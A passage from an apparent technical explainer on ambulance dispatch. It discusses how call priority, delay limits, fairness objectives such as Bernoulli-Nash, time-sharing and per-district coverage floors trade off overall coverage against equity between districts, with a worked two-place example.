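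A rule that raises a call's priority as it waits prevents this abandonment. For example, a call could score 1 point if an ambulance can still reach it in time, plus 0.05 points for each minute it has waited. Since all waiting calls gain points at the same rate, a call that comes in more than 20 minutes after another can never overtake it. The Boost schedulers described earlier limit overtaking in the same way. During a long overload, however, everyone's wait still grows and coverage still collapses.

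Changing the order in which calls are served cannot fix a shortage of crews. The controller should estimate whether it can meet the cap over the next hour or so, and warn the dispatch centre early enough to bring in crews from neighbouring regions. Until they arrive, it is better to decide who waits by medical urgency than by whether a call can still count towards coverage.

Dispatchers can also limit the delay that the controller adds. For example, they could bar it from sending an ambulance that would arrive more than 5 minutes after the closest idle one. The controller can always follow this rule by sending the closest ambulance. In the earlier example from the Utrecht heuristic, it would have to send the ambulance that was 14 minutes away instead of the one that was 35 minutes away, even though neither could arrive on time. It also couldn't send an ambulance 11 minutes away when another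 was 3 minutes away, so some coverage would be lost. The rule doesn't limit the total wait, which may be long even with the closest ambulance.

### The same districts late every time

Every limit so far applies to the region's calls pooled together, so none depends on which callers wait longest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calls wait 40 minutes. These could be scattered across the region or be every call from one village. Coverage, mean lateness, CVaR and the longest wait are the same in both cases, so any limit on the pooled distribution that allows one also allows the other.

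Jagtenberg studies this problem for the placement of ambulances. If u_i measures how well the service treats people in place i, and d_i is that place's share of calls, there are three ways to combine them:

| Objective | Formula to maximise |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of d_i × u_i |
| Egalitarian | The smallest u_i |
| Bernoulli-Nash | The product of u_i^(d_i) |

Maximising coverage is utilitarian, and tends to move ambulances to cities at the expense of remote areas. The egalitarian objective depends only on the place that is hardest to serve, so optimising it usually makes the service worse overall. Jagtenberg also argues that equal outcomes are not obviously fair, because serving remote places takes far more resources. She prefers the Bernoulli-Nash objective as a compromise. It multiplies the utilities u_i of all places, and the product is zero if any u_i is zero, so the planner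 cannot neglect any place completely.

Her example has two villages and one ambulance that can wait anywhere on the road between them. The utility u_i falls steadily with distance from the ambulance. If one village has 80% of the calls, the utilitarian objective places the ambulance in that village, and the egalitarian objective places it halfway between the two. The Bernoulli-Nash objective places it a fifth of the way from that village to the other.

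If u_i is 1 for a place within the threshold and 0 otherwise, a single uncovered place makes the product of the u_i values zero. When there are too few ambulances to cover every place, every plan scores zero, so the planner can't use the objective to choose between them. Jagtenberg also uses survival functions, which avoid this problem because they stay above zero at any distance.

Another way to avoid this is time-sharing, which Jagtenberg examines in a separate chapter. The service alternates between several ambulance arrangements so that no place is always without cover. In an invented region, a town with 80% of the calls is 30 minutes from a village with the other 20%. The region has one ambulance, which is always free when a call comes in and can wait in the town, in the village or halfway between them. The response-time threshold is eight minutes.

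| Plan | Coverage in the town | Coverage in the village | Coverage overall | Longest drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the town | 100% | 0% | 80% | 30 min |
| 80% of the time in the town | 80% | 20% | 68% | 30 min |
| 70% of the time in the town | 70% | 30% | 62% | 30 min |
| Half the time in each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30 min |
| Always halfway | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15 min |

The second plan is the best choice under the Bernoulli-Nash objective if u_i is each place's coverage. It gives the village some protection but lowers overall coverage by 12 percentage points. This time-sharing spreads the long waits more fairly, but it also increases the share of calls with a 30-minute drive from 20% to 32%, so a CVaR limit on all calls could rule it out. Only the halfway base shortens the longest drive, and it leaves nobody within the threshold. Fairness between districts and protection of the tail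 are therefore separate aims, and a city that wants both needs a limit for each.

A city can also set a floor for each district, requiring

P(T ≤ τ | the call is from district i) ≥ f_i.

In the same region, a floor of 30% for both places leads to the third plan. Each extra percentage point of coverage for the village lowers overall coverage by 0.6 points. A Lagrangian learner would use a separate multiplier for each district, so an on-time arrival would earn more reward in a district below its floor. Floors are easier to explain to a council than a product of powers, and the council can see in advance how much overall coverage it would lose.

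A coverage floor, like coverage itself, doesn't measure how late the late calls are. A district that no ambulance can reach in time has zero coverage, so it can't meet any floor above zero. The city would do better to limit the mean response time there.

Small districts are also hard to judge from their records. A village with 50 calls a year and a true coverage of 80% will often record between 74% and 86% by chance. A multiplier adjusted using one year's figures would mostly reflect chance. The city can pool several years of calls or calculate the village's coverage from driving times and ambulance positions. The second method doesn't require waiting for emergencies, but it relies on the simulator modeling the roads to that village correctly.
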